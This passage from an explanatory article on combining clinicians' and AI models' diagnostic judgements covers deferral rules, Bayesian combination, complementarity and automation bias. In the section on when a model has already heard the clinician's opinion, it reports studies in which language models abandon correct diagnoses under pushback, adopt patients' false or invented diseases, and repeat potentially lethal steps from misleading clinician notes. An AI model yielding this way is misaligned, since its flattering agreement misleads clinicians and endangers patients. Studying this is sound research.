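All these results come from simulations on old records. For the cases CoDoC deferred, the simulation used opinions that clinicians had given before any rule selected cases for them.

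### Guidance, questions and waiting

In the rules described so far, the clinician gets no help from the model on a deferred case. Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2025) object in *MedGellan* that either the human or the machine therefore always decides unassisted. They propose that a language model write guidance for the physician instead. Their evidence is preliminary because another language model played the physician. With guidance, the simulated physician found more of the recorded diagnoses, but with some models it also made more incorrect diagnoses.

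Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, combine guidance with deferral. Their language model reads spinal MRI reports and estimates the probability that the patient has stenosis, a narrowing around the nerves. The model decides the clear cases and defers those with probabilities nearest 50% to the clinician, who also receives the estimate, one reason for the diagnosis and one against it.

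In a pilot, 20 biomedical researchers judged the 30 most uncertain of 540 test cases. Participants first answered alone. If they disagreed with the model, they saw its guidance and could change their answer. Every participant became more accurate with guidance, and on average they outperformed the model. They were more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong, so they weren't simply deferring to it.

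However, none of the participants specialised in spinal disorders, and a specialist might have benefited less. Participants also learned from the guidance that the model disagreed, which is useful even without reasons, so the pilot can't show how much the reasons added. The deferral rule is a version of Chow's rule because it depends only on the model's uncertainty. If guidance makes clinicians more accurate, a rule based on their unaided performance will defer too few cases, and the hospital will need new data to correct it.

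Sometimes the best response to uncertainty is to ask the patient another question. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three language models, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra, choose between diagnosing the patient, asking for one more fact and passing the case to a clinician. They presented each of 50 synthetic patients with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence revealed, which made 200 situations. The models did not all choose the same action in 137 of them. Qwen asked for more information half the time even when it had all the evidence.

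Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same situations with only two options, to diagnose or to abstain.

| Qwen's result | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The third option prevented 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses, but it led to almost as many new mistakes in other cases and to 27 fewer correct diagnoses. Qwen's questions were not clearly useful either. It made a correct diagnosis in 43.8% of cases after receiving a fact it had asked for, compared with 38.1% after a random fact, a difference that could be due to chance. It committed to a diagnosis more often after its own question, but those diagnoses were no more accurate.

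The benchmark doesn't record how a clinician would have done on these patients. It counts a deferral as no diagnosis, whether the clinician would have recognised the disease or missed it. The results can show that Qwen gave up many correct answers by deferring, but not whether deferring would have helped or harmed patients.

In an emergency call, evidence arrives without the model choosing the questions. The DoC system of Ge and colleagues, tested in the earlier comparison with an emergency medical technician, follows the conversation and chooses when to name a diagnosis. "Defer" here means waiting for more evidence, not handing the case over. Records of past calls include the diagnosis but not when it became clear, so the team estimated that moment.

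1. Train a model to diagnose from complete conversations.
2. Give it each conversation in growing portions, and sample eight diagnoses at each point.
3. Find the earliest point, after the opening exchanges, from which at least six of the eight are always right.
4. Label everything before that point "defer" and everything after it with the diagnosis, and train a new model on those labels.

The team then rewarded this model for committing to a diagnosis early, being right the first time and staying right afterwards. For accuracy, a correct first diagnosis earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4.5, and never committing lost 1.5. On these points alone, committing is better than never committing when the chance of being right is above 55%, which is Chow's rule with a different penalty for mistakes.

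Over three training runs, the model's first diagnosis was right in 76.7% of the simulated emergency calls and came after about a fifth of the conversation. In a second dataset, of doctors taking patients' histories, it was right in only 51.2%. The technician rated the model's behaviour helpful in 35 of the 60 emergency calls, neutral in 5 and harmful in 20. The most common complaint was a wrong diagnosis, but others were that the diagnosis came at a bad time, changed later or never came. A badly timed diagnosis can therefore do harm even when the final answer is right. The technician knew the correct diagnosis when giving the ratings, which may have made early mistakes look worse than they would have during the call.

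### What deferral rules take for granted

To estimate C(x), a hospital needs past cases with both a clinician's opinion and a true diagnosis, including enough patients who had the disease. In the screening example, the radiologist found 12 of 20 cancers. With only 20 cancers, the radiologist's true sensitivity on low-scored mammograms could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. At the same reading cost, the value of k above which deferral is worthwhile could then be anywhere from 6 to 14. Hospitals would most like to automate the lowest-scored cases, but cancers are rarest there, so those cases provide the least evidence for estimating C(x).

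CoDoC needed few cases for tuning. On the US mammograms, it outperformed both the model and the radiologists after tuning on data with only 26 cancers. When the team applied the model from the UK test to a US population not used in its training, 40 local cases were enough for CoDoC to outperform both. These results are encouraging, but they come from a few datasets, and a hospital would need a separate test set to check whether tuning on its own small sample had worked.

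Using the rule also reduces the data available, because clinicians no longer judge the cases that the model keeps. The hospital then can't tell whether clinicians have become better than the model at those cases. It can check by sending clinicians a random sample of those cases. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a method that handles missing expert annotations and controls how much work each expert gets.

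Deferral rules also assume that future clinicians will perform like those in the tuning data. Dvijotham and colleagues tested this with UK readers whose opinions were not used in tuning. CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity. But these readers worked in the same screening programme as those whose opinions were used. The Norwegian endoscopists would be a harder test because their detection rates differed widely even within one group. A rule based on their average would send too few cases to the best endoscopists and too many to the worst.

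One solution is to estimate C(x) separately for each clinician, which takes even more data. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how researchers have extended learning to defer from one expert to several, and then to a population of experts. But even these individual estimates go out of date if clinicians lose skill or become more tired over time. Researchers are still working on this problem, for example in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

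The optimal rule also treats t as fixed, which is reasonable only while clinicians have spare time. If a new scanner pushed more scores into the middle range, the number of deferred cases could suddenly double. Each additional case would then delay the others, so t for one patient would depend on how many others were deferred. A hospital with a fixed number of readers can raise t until the rule defers only as many cases as they can handle. Clinicians would still see the cases where they add most, but the model would settle some that they would have judged better.

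Finally, the rules assume that clinicians judge a deferred case as they would have judged it in an ordinary list. In the screening example, 1% of all the women have cancer, but 7.5% of the 200 deferred ones do. A radiologist who knows this may flag more women, and one who reads only difficult cases may tire sooner. Clinicians can also infer from a deferral that the model was unsure. Dvijotham and colleagues assumed that clinicians and the model judge cases independently, and they call for prospective studies where clinicians use the model as an aid. The section on how advice is presented describes an experiment that tests how a model's abstention affects clinicians' decisions.

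### Assigning whole tasks

In a 2026 article in *NEJM AI*, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose dividing the work by task instead of by case. Under this approach, a hospital might let a model triage every chest X-ray and leave every treatment decision to a clinician. The optimal rule still applies, but x now contains only the kind of task, and the costs are averages over all cases of that task.

Dividing by task requires a hospital to estimate only the average performance of the model and of the clinicians on each task, which takes far fewer cases than estimating performance at every score. Staff know in advance which work is theirs, and a change in the scores can't suddenly increase their caseload. Dividing by task also suits tasks in which one side always lacks essential information, such as choosing treatment for the two men with prostate cancer.

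The disadvantage is that an average does not show which cases the weaker side handles better. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists whole tasks on which language models reportedly outperform physicians, including gathering information, diagnosis and choosing tests with costs in mind. Even when a model is better overall, deferring some cases to clinicians can help. All five tuberculosis systems did significantly better than the radiologists overall, yet deferring some X-rays to those radiologists improved three of the five.

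If only accuracy mattered, assigning the whole task to the model would have been the right choice for the other two systems. The hospital would have avoided the burden of a deferral rule and lost almost no accuracy. It can find out whether a rule might help by repeating the team's check, fitting the most flexible rule it can to its own past cases and measuring the improvement. This check overestimates the benefit, so a small improvement is a good reason to assign the whole task to either the model or the clinician. A large improvement justifies testing a rule on new cases, where some of the improvement will disappear.

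## Combining the two judgements instead of choosing one

A hospital that has both a model's prediction and a clinician's judgement for a patient can treat both as evidence when calculating how likely the disease is, whereas a deferral rule uses only one of them.

### Multiplying the evidence

Suppose 2% of patients have a disease. The clinician flags 60% of the patients who have it and 10% of those who don't, so a flag from the clinician has a likelihood ratio of 6. The model flags 80% and 8%, which gives a ratio of 10. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of disease by the ratio for each finding. If both flag the same patient:

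1. The odds start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.
2. The model's flag multiplies them by 10. That gives 10 to 49, a probability of 17%.
3. The clinician's flag multiplies them by 6. That gives 60 to 49, a probability of 55%.

Clearing a patient also has a likelihood ratio. The clinician clears 40% of diseased patients and 90% of healthy ones, so the ratio is 0.44. The model clears 20% and 92%, so its ratio is 0.22. If the model flags a patient whom the clinician clears, the probability of disease is about 8%. If the clinician flags a patient whom the model clears, the probability is 2.6%. A hospital that investigates any risk above 5% would investigate only the first patient.

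As with two annotators, multiplying the ratios is valid only if the errors are independent. For example, a clinician who sees the model's answer first, then randomly confirms 74% of its flags and randomly flags 4.4% of the patients it cleared, would have the same sensitivity (60%) and specificity (90%) as before, but their judgement would add no information to the model's.

| Model | Clinician | Probability of disease, independent errors | Probability of disease, clinician adds nothing |
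|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 55% | 17% |
| Flags | Clears | 8% | 17% |
| Clears | Flags | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Clears | Clears | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The value of a second opinion depends on how much its errors overlap with those of the first. A hospital can measure this overlap only on past cases where it has both opinions and the true diagnosis.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study fixed formulas that take only a calibrated probability from the model and another from the clinician, and return a yes or no. They prove that any such formula will sometimes be less accurate than the worse of the two, unless it practically always follows the same one. Having one side correct only the other's obvious errors is guaranteed to avoid this.

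Physicians can count the same evidence twice when they combine an AI's recommendation with their own judgement, just as a poorly designed formula can. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a physician who doesn't realise that the AI's recommendation already reflects test results the physician has taken into account. In this model, if the overlap is large enough, a weak but informative AI system makes the physician's decisions worse.

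### Weighting by confidence

Reducing each judgement to yes or no discards information, such as how certain the clinician is. Suppose the clinician's flag has a likelihood ratio of 20 when the clinician is certain and 2 when hesitant. If the model also flags the patient and the errors are independent, the probability of disease is 80% in the first case and 29% in the second.

Using confidence to combine the two judgements helps only if more confident judgements are more often right in the setting where the hospital uses them. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, general practitioners who were more confident about written cases were more often right. When actors played the patients, confidence and accuracy were unrelated.

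In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out when it helps to combine a person's judgement with a model's, weighting each by its confidence. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks name the objects in noisy photographs, and each person rated their confidence as low, medium or high. On the noisiest photographs, a formula that combined only the answers of a person and a network was right 63.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.8% when the formula also used their confidence and their known tendencies to confuse particular objects.

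The researchers set a demanding test for complementarity, since a person and a network had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. The pair's advantage was that its members made different errors. The correlation between their underlying scores was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people or two networks. If h and m measure how well the human and the machine separate right answers from wrong ones, and ρ is the correlation between their scores, the strength of the pair is

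√((h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²))

Two people with a strength of 1 each and a correlation of 0.7 have a combined strength of 1.08. Replacing one of them with an equally strong network, at a correlation of 0.4, raises this to 1.20. At the same correlation, a network with a strength of only 0.8 gives 1.09, so it still adds slightly more than a second person. If the network's strength is 0.7, the combined strength falls to 1.05, and a second person would be the better choice. The same reasoning applies in reverse when the network is much stronger than the person. A person and a network are therefore complementary in this sense only when they are fairly close in accuracy, though a lower correlation allows a wider gap.

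These networks are old and the task was not medical, so the correlations may be quite different for a radiologist and a current model.

### Mixed groups of physicians and language models

Open-ended diagnoses are harder to combine than yes-or-no judgements because there are thousands of possible answers. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases with 40,762 diagnostic lists from physicians, and gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Software matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then scored points equal to its source's weight divided by its rank on the list, with weights based on the source's accuracy on other cases.

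Suppose a physician with a weight of 0.4 lists pulmonary embolism first and pneumonia second, while a model with a weight of 0.5 lists heart failure first and pulmonary embolism second. Pulmonary embolism gets 0.4 + 0.5/2 = 0.65 points, heart failure 0.5 and pneumonia 0.2. Pulmonary embolism ranks first overall, even though the model has the higher weight and lists heart failure first.

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, yet adding a single physician improved all five. The correct diagnosis was missing from a model's list in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, so they supplied a diagnosis the model had missed in between a tenth and a fifth of all cases. Groups of five physicians listed 55% to 65% of the diagnoses that a model missed.

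The method also benefits because physicians and models tend to make different mistakes. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom put the same wrong diagnosis first, so points for wrong answers were split among different diagnoses while points for the right one added up. Two language models shared a wrong answer more often, so adding a second model helps less than one would expect from its accuracy.

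Zöller and colleagues caution that the gain is probably an upper bound for clinical practice, because editors may have chosen the cases for their educational value and left out many simple ones. The models are also from 2024 or earlier. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares five newer AI systems with physicians on 150 primary care cases. All five systems got the leading diagnosis wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician was wrong too. Physicians could therefore add little when all five systems failed, although the reference diagnosis may have been doubtful in some of those cases. A hospital with only one system has more to gain from a second opinion, since all five systems were correct in only 70 cases.

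### Who wins the disagreements

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive conditions for complementarity, which they call synergy, that hold for any way of combining two yes-or-no judgements. Suppose that whenever the clinician and the AI agree, the final decision follows them. It can then differ from the AI's answer only when it sides with the clinician. Each time the clinician rightly overrules the AI, the combination gains a case on the AI alone, and each time the clinician wrongly overrules it, the combination loses one. It therefore beats the AI alone exactly when

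cases where the clinician rightly overrules the AI > cases where the clinician wrongly overrules the AI

By the same argument, the combined judgement beats the clinician alone exactly when the AI corrects the clinician more often than it misleads them. Both conditions must hold for complementarity.

The researchers checked the conditions against seven clinical datasets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In all seven, the AI corrected more errors than it caused, so the outcome depended on the cases where clinicians overruled it.

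| Task | Clinicians first | AI | Final decision | Rightly overruled AI | Wrongly overruled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
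| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Only the last three show complementarity, and they are the three where the clinicians were initially at least as accurate as the AI. The large gain on spinal X-rays comes from only 12 images. Participants in that study sometimes dropped an answer on which they and the AI had agreed, wrongly in 16 cases and rightly in 10. The general form of the theorem subtracts this net loss of six from the gain on each side, and both gains were large enough to offset it.

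Counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that the combination fell short in the four studies mainly because clinicians too seldom followed the more accurate AI. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they kept their own 59% to 84% of the time. Campagner and colleagues instead blame a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages clinicians from correcting it. But clinicians whose first answer was right kept it against a wrong AI 85% to 91% of the time, so the AI hardly discouraged them. *RareLens* (2026) reports a more extreme case in rare diseases. The model alone completed 21.3% of cases fully correctly, physicians with its help 10.0% and physicians without it 0.8%.

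A hospital can also have a second clinician settle disagreements between the first clinician and an AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines this procedure when the first clinician and the AI judge the case separately and the second clinician also works without the AI. If each clinician is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and all errors are independent, the procedure is right 82.6% of the time. If the AI is instead right 90% of the time, the procedure is right only 86.8% of the time, so the hospital would do better to follow the AI alone.

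Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with recorded judgements from ten datasets, four of them medical. In all ten, it was more accurate than people who had received the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The advantage came from cases where the AI was right and the first person disagreed. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of those cases, whereas people advised by the AI switched to its answer in 34%. The advised people did better when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right 77% of the time. The procedure needs a second reader for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

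### Ruling patients out and ruling them in

Correlated judgements are an advantage in some arrangements. With a rule-out device, the model clears low-scoring patients and the clinician reads the rest, so a patient counts as positive only if both flag them. With a rule-in device, the model refers high-scoring patients directly and the clinician reads the rest, so a patient counts as positive if either flags them.

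Take the clinician and model from the first example, with sensitivities of 60% and 80%. If they find diseased patients independently, letting either rule out disease gives a sensitivity of 0.60 × 0.80, or 48%. If the model also flags every diseased patient the clinician finds, sensitivity stays at the clinician's 60%. Overlap has the opposite effect when either can rule disease in. Sensitivity is then 92% if the judgements are independent, but 80% if the model flags every diseased patient the clinician finds.

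In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove that, for scores in general, a rule-out device works best when the model and the radiologist agree about diseased patients but raise different false alarms about healthy ones. They also prove that a rule-in device works best when the two find different diseased patients but raise the same false alarms.

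Using AI to rule out cancer seems well suited to mammograms. In a Swedish dataset of 873 women with cancer and 7,850 without, the correlation between the AI's scores and the radiologist's decisions was 0.67 for women with cancer and only 0.07 for healthy women. Mastrianni and colleagues calculated that if the AI had cleared about half of the healthy women, specificity would have risen by 4 to 7 percentage points and sensitivity would have fallen by at most 0.2 points in all four breast-density groups. However, the AI was more accurate than the radiologist in these data, and at more cautious settings the combination generally did worse than the AI alone.

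A model can help even when it is less accurate than the clinicians. On American mammograms from Emory University, the AI had an AUROC of 0.789, compared with 0.847 for the radiologists. When the AI cleared half of the healthy cases, the radiologists' specificity rose from 77% to 88%, but their sensitivity fell from 76% to 70%. Radiologists could make a similar trade by recalling fewer women, so the useful comparison is with radiologists working alone at the same specificity. At the AI's strictest setting, where it cleared 70% of healthy cases, the combination found more cancers than radiologists alone at the same specificity, as long as the false positive rate was below about 15%.

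That advantage is less certain than the theorem. The data included only one operating point for the radiologists, so the researchers assumed that the rest of the radiologists' curve had the same shape as the AI's. They also assumed that radiologists would keep the same threshold after the AI had removed the easy cases, though they consider this unlikely.

### When the model has already heard the opinion

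All these calculations require the model to form its judgement without knowing the clinician's. If a clinician tells a language model which disease they suspect, the model's answer partly reflects the clinician's opinion. The model can reasonably give that opinion some weight, but a hospital that then treats the model's agreement as a second opinion is counting the clinician's opinion twice.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how a clinician's input changes a model's recommendations, using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models at various reasoning settings, 21 versions in all. They gave each version the case alone, then with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and then with a misleading list that left out the right diagnosis. They instructed the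 model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

The models drew on the lists anyway. The share of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. The expert's list made the models include the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain is copying, because the list contained the diagnosis. The misleading list made them include it 5.4 points less often. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

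The misleading lists included 27 steps that physicians judged could kill a patient, such as a harmful delay or procedure. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of them at least once in 20 attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%.

In a further test, the simulated clinician argued against the model's diagnosis. GPT-4o gave in 100% of the time when the clinician was right and 97% of the time when the clinician was wrong. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.03, which makes it almost useless as evidence that the clinician is right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning gave in about 26% of the time when the clinician was right and 6% when the clinician was wrong, a ratio of about 4. A model that gives in less often is less likely to accept a valid correction, but its agreement is stronger evidence that the clinician is right.

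Patients' beliefs have a similar effect. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested nine models on 1,391 cases. A simulated patient described their symptoms, received a diagnosis and then insisted over three messages that they had a different disease, without reporting new symptoms. The models adopted the patient's false belief in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the suggested disease resembled the true one. The rate was 43.0% when patients said that their case was rare and that doctors had long dismissed them. Gemma-3-27B accepted an invented disease in half of the conversations, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

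When patients expressed mild doubt without suggesting a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. Some of the first diagnoses were wrong, so a change could have been an improvement, but every model became less accurate when patients pressed a false belief. On exam-style cases with a plausible wrong suggestion, accuracy fell by 11.3 to 31.9 percentage points. The two newest commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, each lost about 12 points, although the researchers had switched off their extended reasoning.

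Even when the models had given a diagnosis their top confidence rating, they abandoned it after a mild expression of doubt in 27% to 93% of conversations, depending on the model. A confidence score measured on cases without pushback may therefore not apply to an answer given after pushback.

Lopez and colleagues found that when the clinician's notes began with a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning, GPT-5 recovered the 10 points of accuracy it had lost to the misleading list and kept the benefit of the expert's list. For models that are easily swayed by the clinician's opinion, the researchers recommend asking for the model's diagnosis before giving it the clinician's. A hospital that wants to combine the two should save that first answer and use it in the calculation, even if the model changes it later. The clinician can still give the model their examination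 findings, as long as they leave out their suspected diagnosis.

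## What clinicians do when a model advises them

When a model advises and a clinician decides, the clinician has to settle each disagreement without a rule or formula. The result therefore depends on how well clinicians can tell right advice from wrong.

### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Appropriate reliance means following advice that is right and rejecting advice that is wrong. The other two combinations are errors.

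| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Appropriate reliance |

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, otology professors and residents diagnosed ear disease from endoscope images, saw a model's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the model's in 499 of 1,300 assessments.

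| | Followed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 379 | 71 at most |
| Advice was wrong | 16 | 33 at least |

The figures for rejected advice are uncertain because 71 of the 104 rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis, and the model may have been wrong in some of those cases too.

The clinicians accepted 79% of the advice they had initially disagreed with, and 96% of the advice they accepted was right. An acceptance rate alone therefore can't show whether clinicians rely on a model too much. Professors accepted less of the advice they had initially disagreed with than junior residents did (66% compared with 80%). They were also more often right after rejecting it, though still in fewer than half of cases. Their final diagnosis was right after 11 of 26 rejections, compared with 8 of 48 for junior residents.

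The clinicians also changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those cases the model had agreed with the right diagnosis, so wrong advice about the diagnosis can't explain those changes.

Following wrong advice is not always automation bias, since the clinician might have made the same mistake alone. To tell the difference, researchers need to know how clinicians judge the same cases without advice.

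Following wrong advice can be reasonable. If the model is more accurate than the clinician and nothing shows when it is wrong, as in the ten-case example, the clinician's best policy is to follow it every time, even though some of its advice will be wrong. A hospital therefore has to weight the harm from wrong advice by how often the model gives it.

### Why trust and behaviour can part

Many studies ask clinicians how much they trust a model instead of observing what they do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Of those 57, 41 mainly used participants' self-reports.

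In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians from a paid online panel to judge 21 short fictional cases each. The AI's recommendation was right in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. They then learned whether the AI had been right, and gained or lost 10 points.

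Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16%). The 112 include 26 decisions that participants did not record within a 45-second limit. Trust was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, so on average participants still sensed that something was amiss.

This is partly because trust comes in degrees, but a nurse must either accept or reject a recommendation. A nurse who accepts anything she rates 4 or higher for trust will accept both a right recommendation rated 6 and a wrong one rated 5. Lower trust changes her decision only if it falls below her threshold. The study's estimates imply an average rating of about 4.7 for right recommendations and 3.9 for wrong ones. Since 3.9 is close to the middle of the scale, it is not very surprising that participants accepted about half of the wrong recommendations.

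Participants may also have accepted advice they doubted because they had no better answer of their own. Nurses do not usually make these diagnoses, and Choudhury and colleagues did not set out to test whether they could. The study had no group that judged the cases unaided, so it can't show how many of the 374 mistakes the AI caused.

Feedback did not make participants noticeably more careful. The AI was right about the first four cases and wrong about the fifth, where 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted its recommendation. Across the ten later cases where the AI was wrong, they accepted 346 of 680 recommendations (51%), even though they had already seen it make a mistake. The later cases may have been harder to judge, so the increase does not show that participants became less careful.

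The results suggest that a hospital should not use a staff survey to check for automation bias. A survey could show that clinicians trust a model less when it is wrong, even if they still follow much of its wrong advice.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using standard categories. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%, so experience gave limited protection.

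Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, compared clinicians' diagnostic accuracy with and without a model's advice. Bihorac (2026) recounts in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* that 457 US clinicians judged cases of acute respiratory failure, and that their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Their accuracy without advice was 73%, and predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 points. If a hospital's model behaved like the biased one for more than about one patient in five, the losses would outweigh the gains.

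Wrong advice from a model can still mislead physicians who have taken a course on AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. One group got unaltered recommendations, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

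In one of those cases, a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disorder that disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. It cited results from a test of the muscles' electrical activity that the physicians had never received. The physicians had contrary evidence, so accepting the recommendation would have been automation bias in the strict sense.

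| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores for those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the advice was probably larger.

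The trial compares flawed advice with good advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. In a separate trial in Pakistan with a similar format, AI-trained physicians who worked without a model scored only 42.6%. The cases and participants may have differed, but physicians with advice that is wrong half the time could still do better than physicians without any. As Bihorac points out, the trial also can't show whether the training helped, because everyone took it.

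Clinicians also miss errors that are not about the diagnosis. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations (invented or false statements) in medical information written by GPT-4o. They found only 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none.

Warnings can somewhat reduce the harm from wrong advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured according to the average rating three other language models gave it. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (95% confidence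 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light acted as a second opinion, so physicians may have improved without becoming better judges of advice. The benefit may also be smaller in practice. Researchers had inserted these errors into ChatGPT's answers, and there was no particular reason to expect other models to make them. If ChatGPT had made the errors itself, the other models might have made the same ones, producing a green light.

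### When evidence contradicts the model

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians recruited online would notice a faulty model once they saw what happened to their patients. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups.

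| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct effectiveness | 50 | 0 |

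Physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates. They gave the drug more often to patients labeled "high sensitivity" and judged it more effective in them. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, but they rated its effectiveness well above zero for both groups.

In the first experiment, the labels looked right because they influenced whom physicians treated. An average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients. At the recovery rates in the table, about 19 patients in the first group and about 14 in the second would recover. A physician who compared only those totals would mistake the effect of treating more patients for a difference in sensitivity.

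That doesn't explain the second experiment, in which recovery was equally likely with or without the drug. The ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which matches the recovery rate among treated patients. Many physicians may have reported that rate without comparing it with the rate among untreated patients. But the ratings for "low sensitivity" patients were about 20 points lower, even though treated patients in that group recovered just as often, so the labels also affected the ratings.

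How reliable physicians thought the AI was and their general attitudes to AI had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug. Every physician saw labels attributed to an AI, so the experiments can't show whether labels from a human expert would have had less influence. Vinas and colleagues concede that following the labels may have been reasonable at first, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the drug. That justification is weaker for the effectiveness ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. A hospital that wants to know whether a model is failing should therefore compare the model's outputs with outcomes rather than wait for clinicians to notice.

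### When clinicians give advice too little weight

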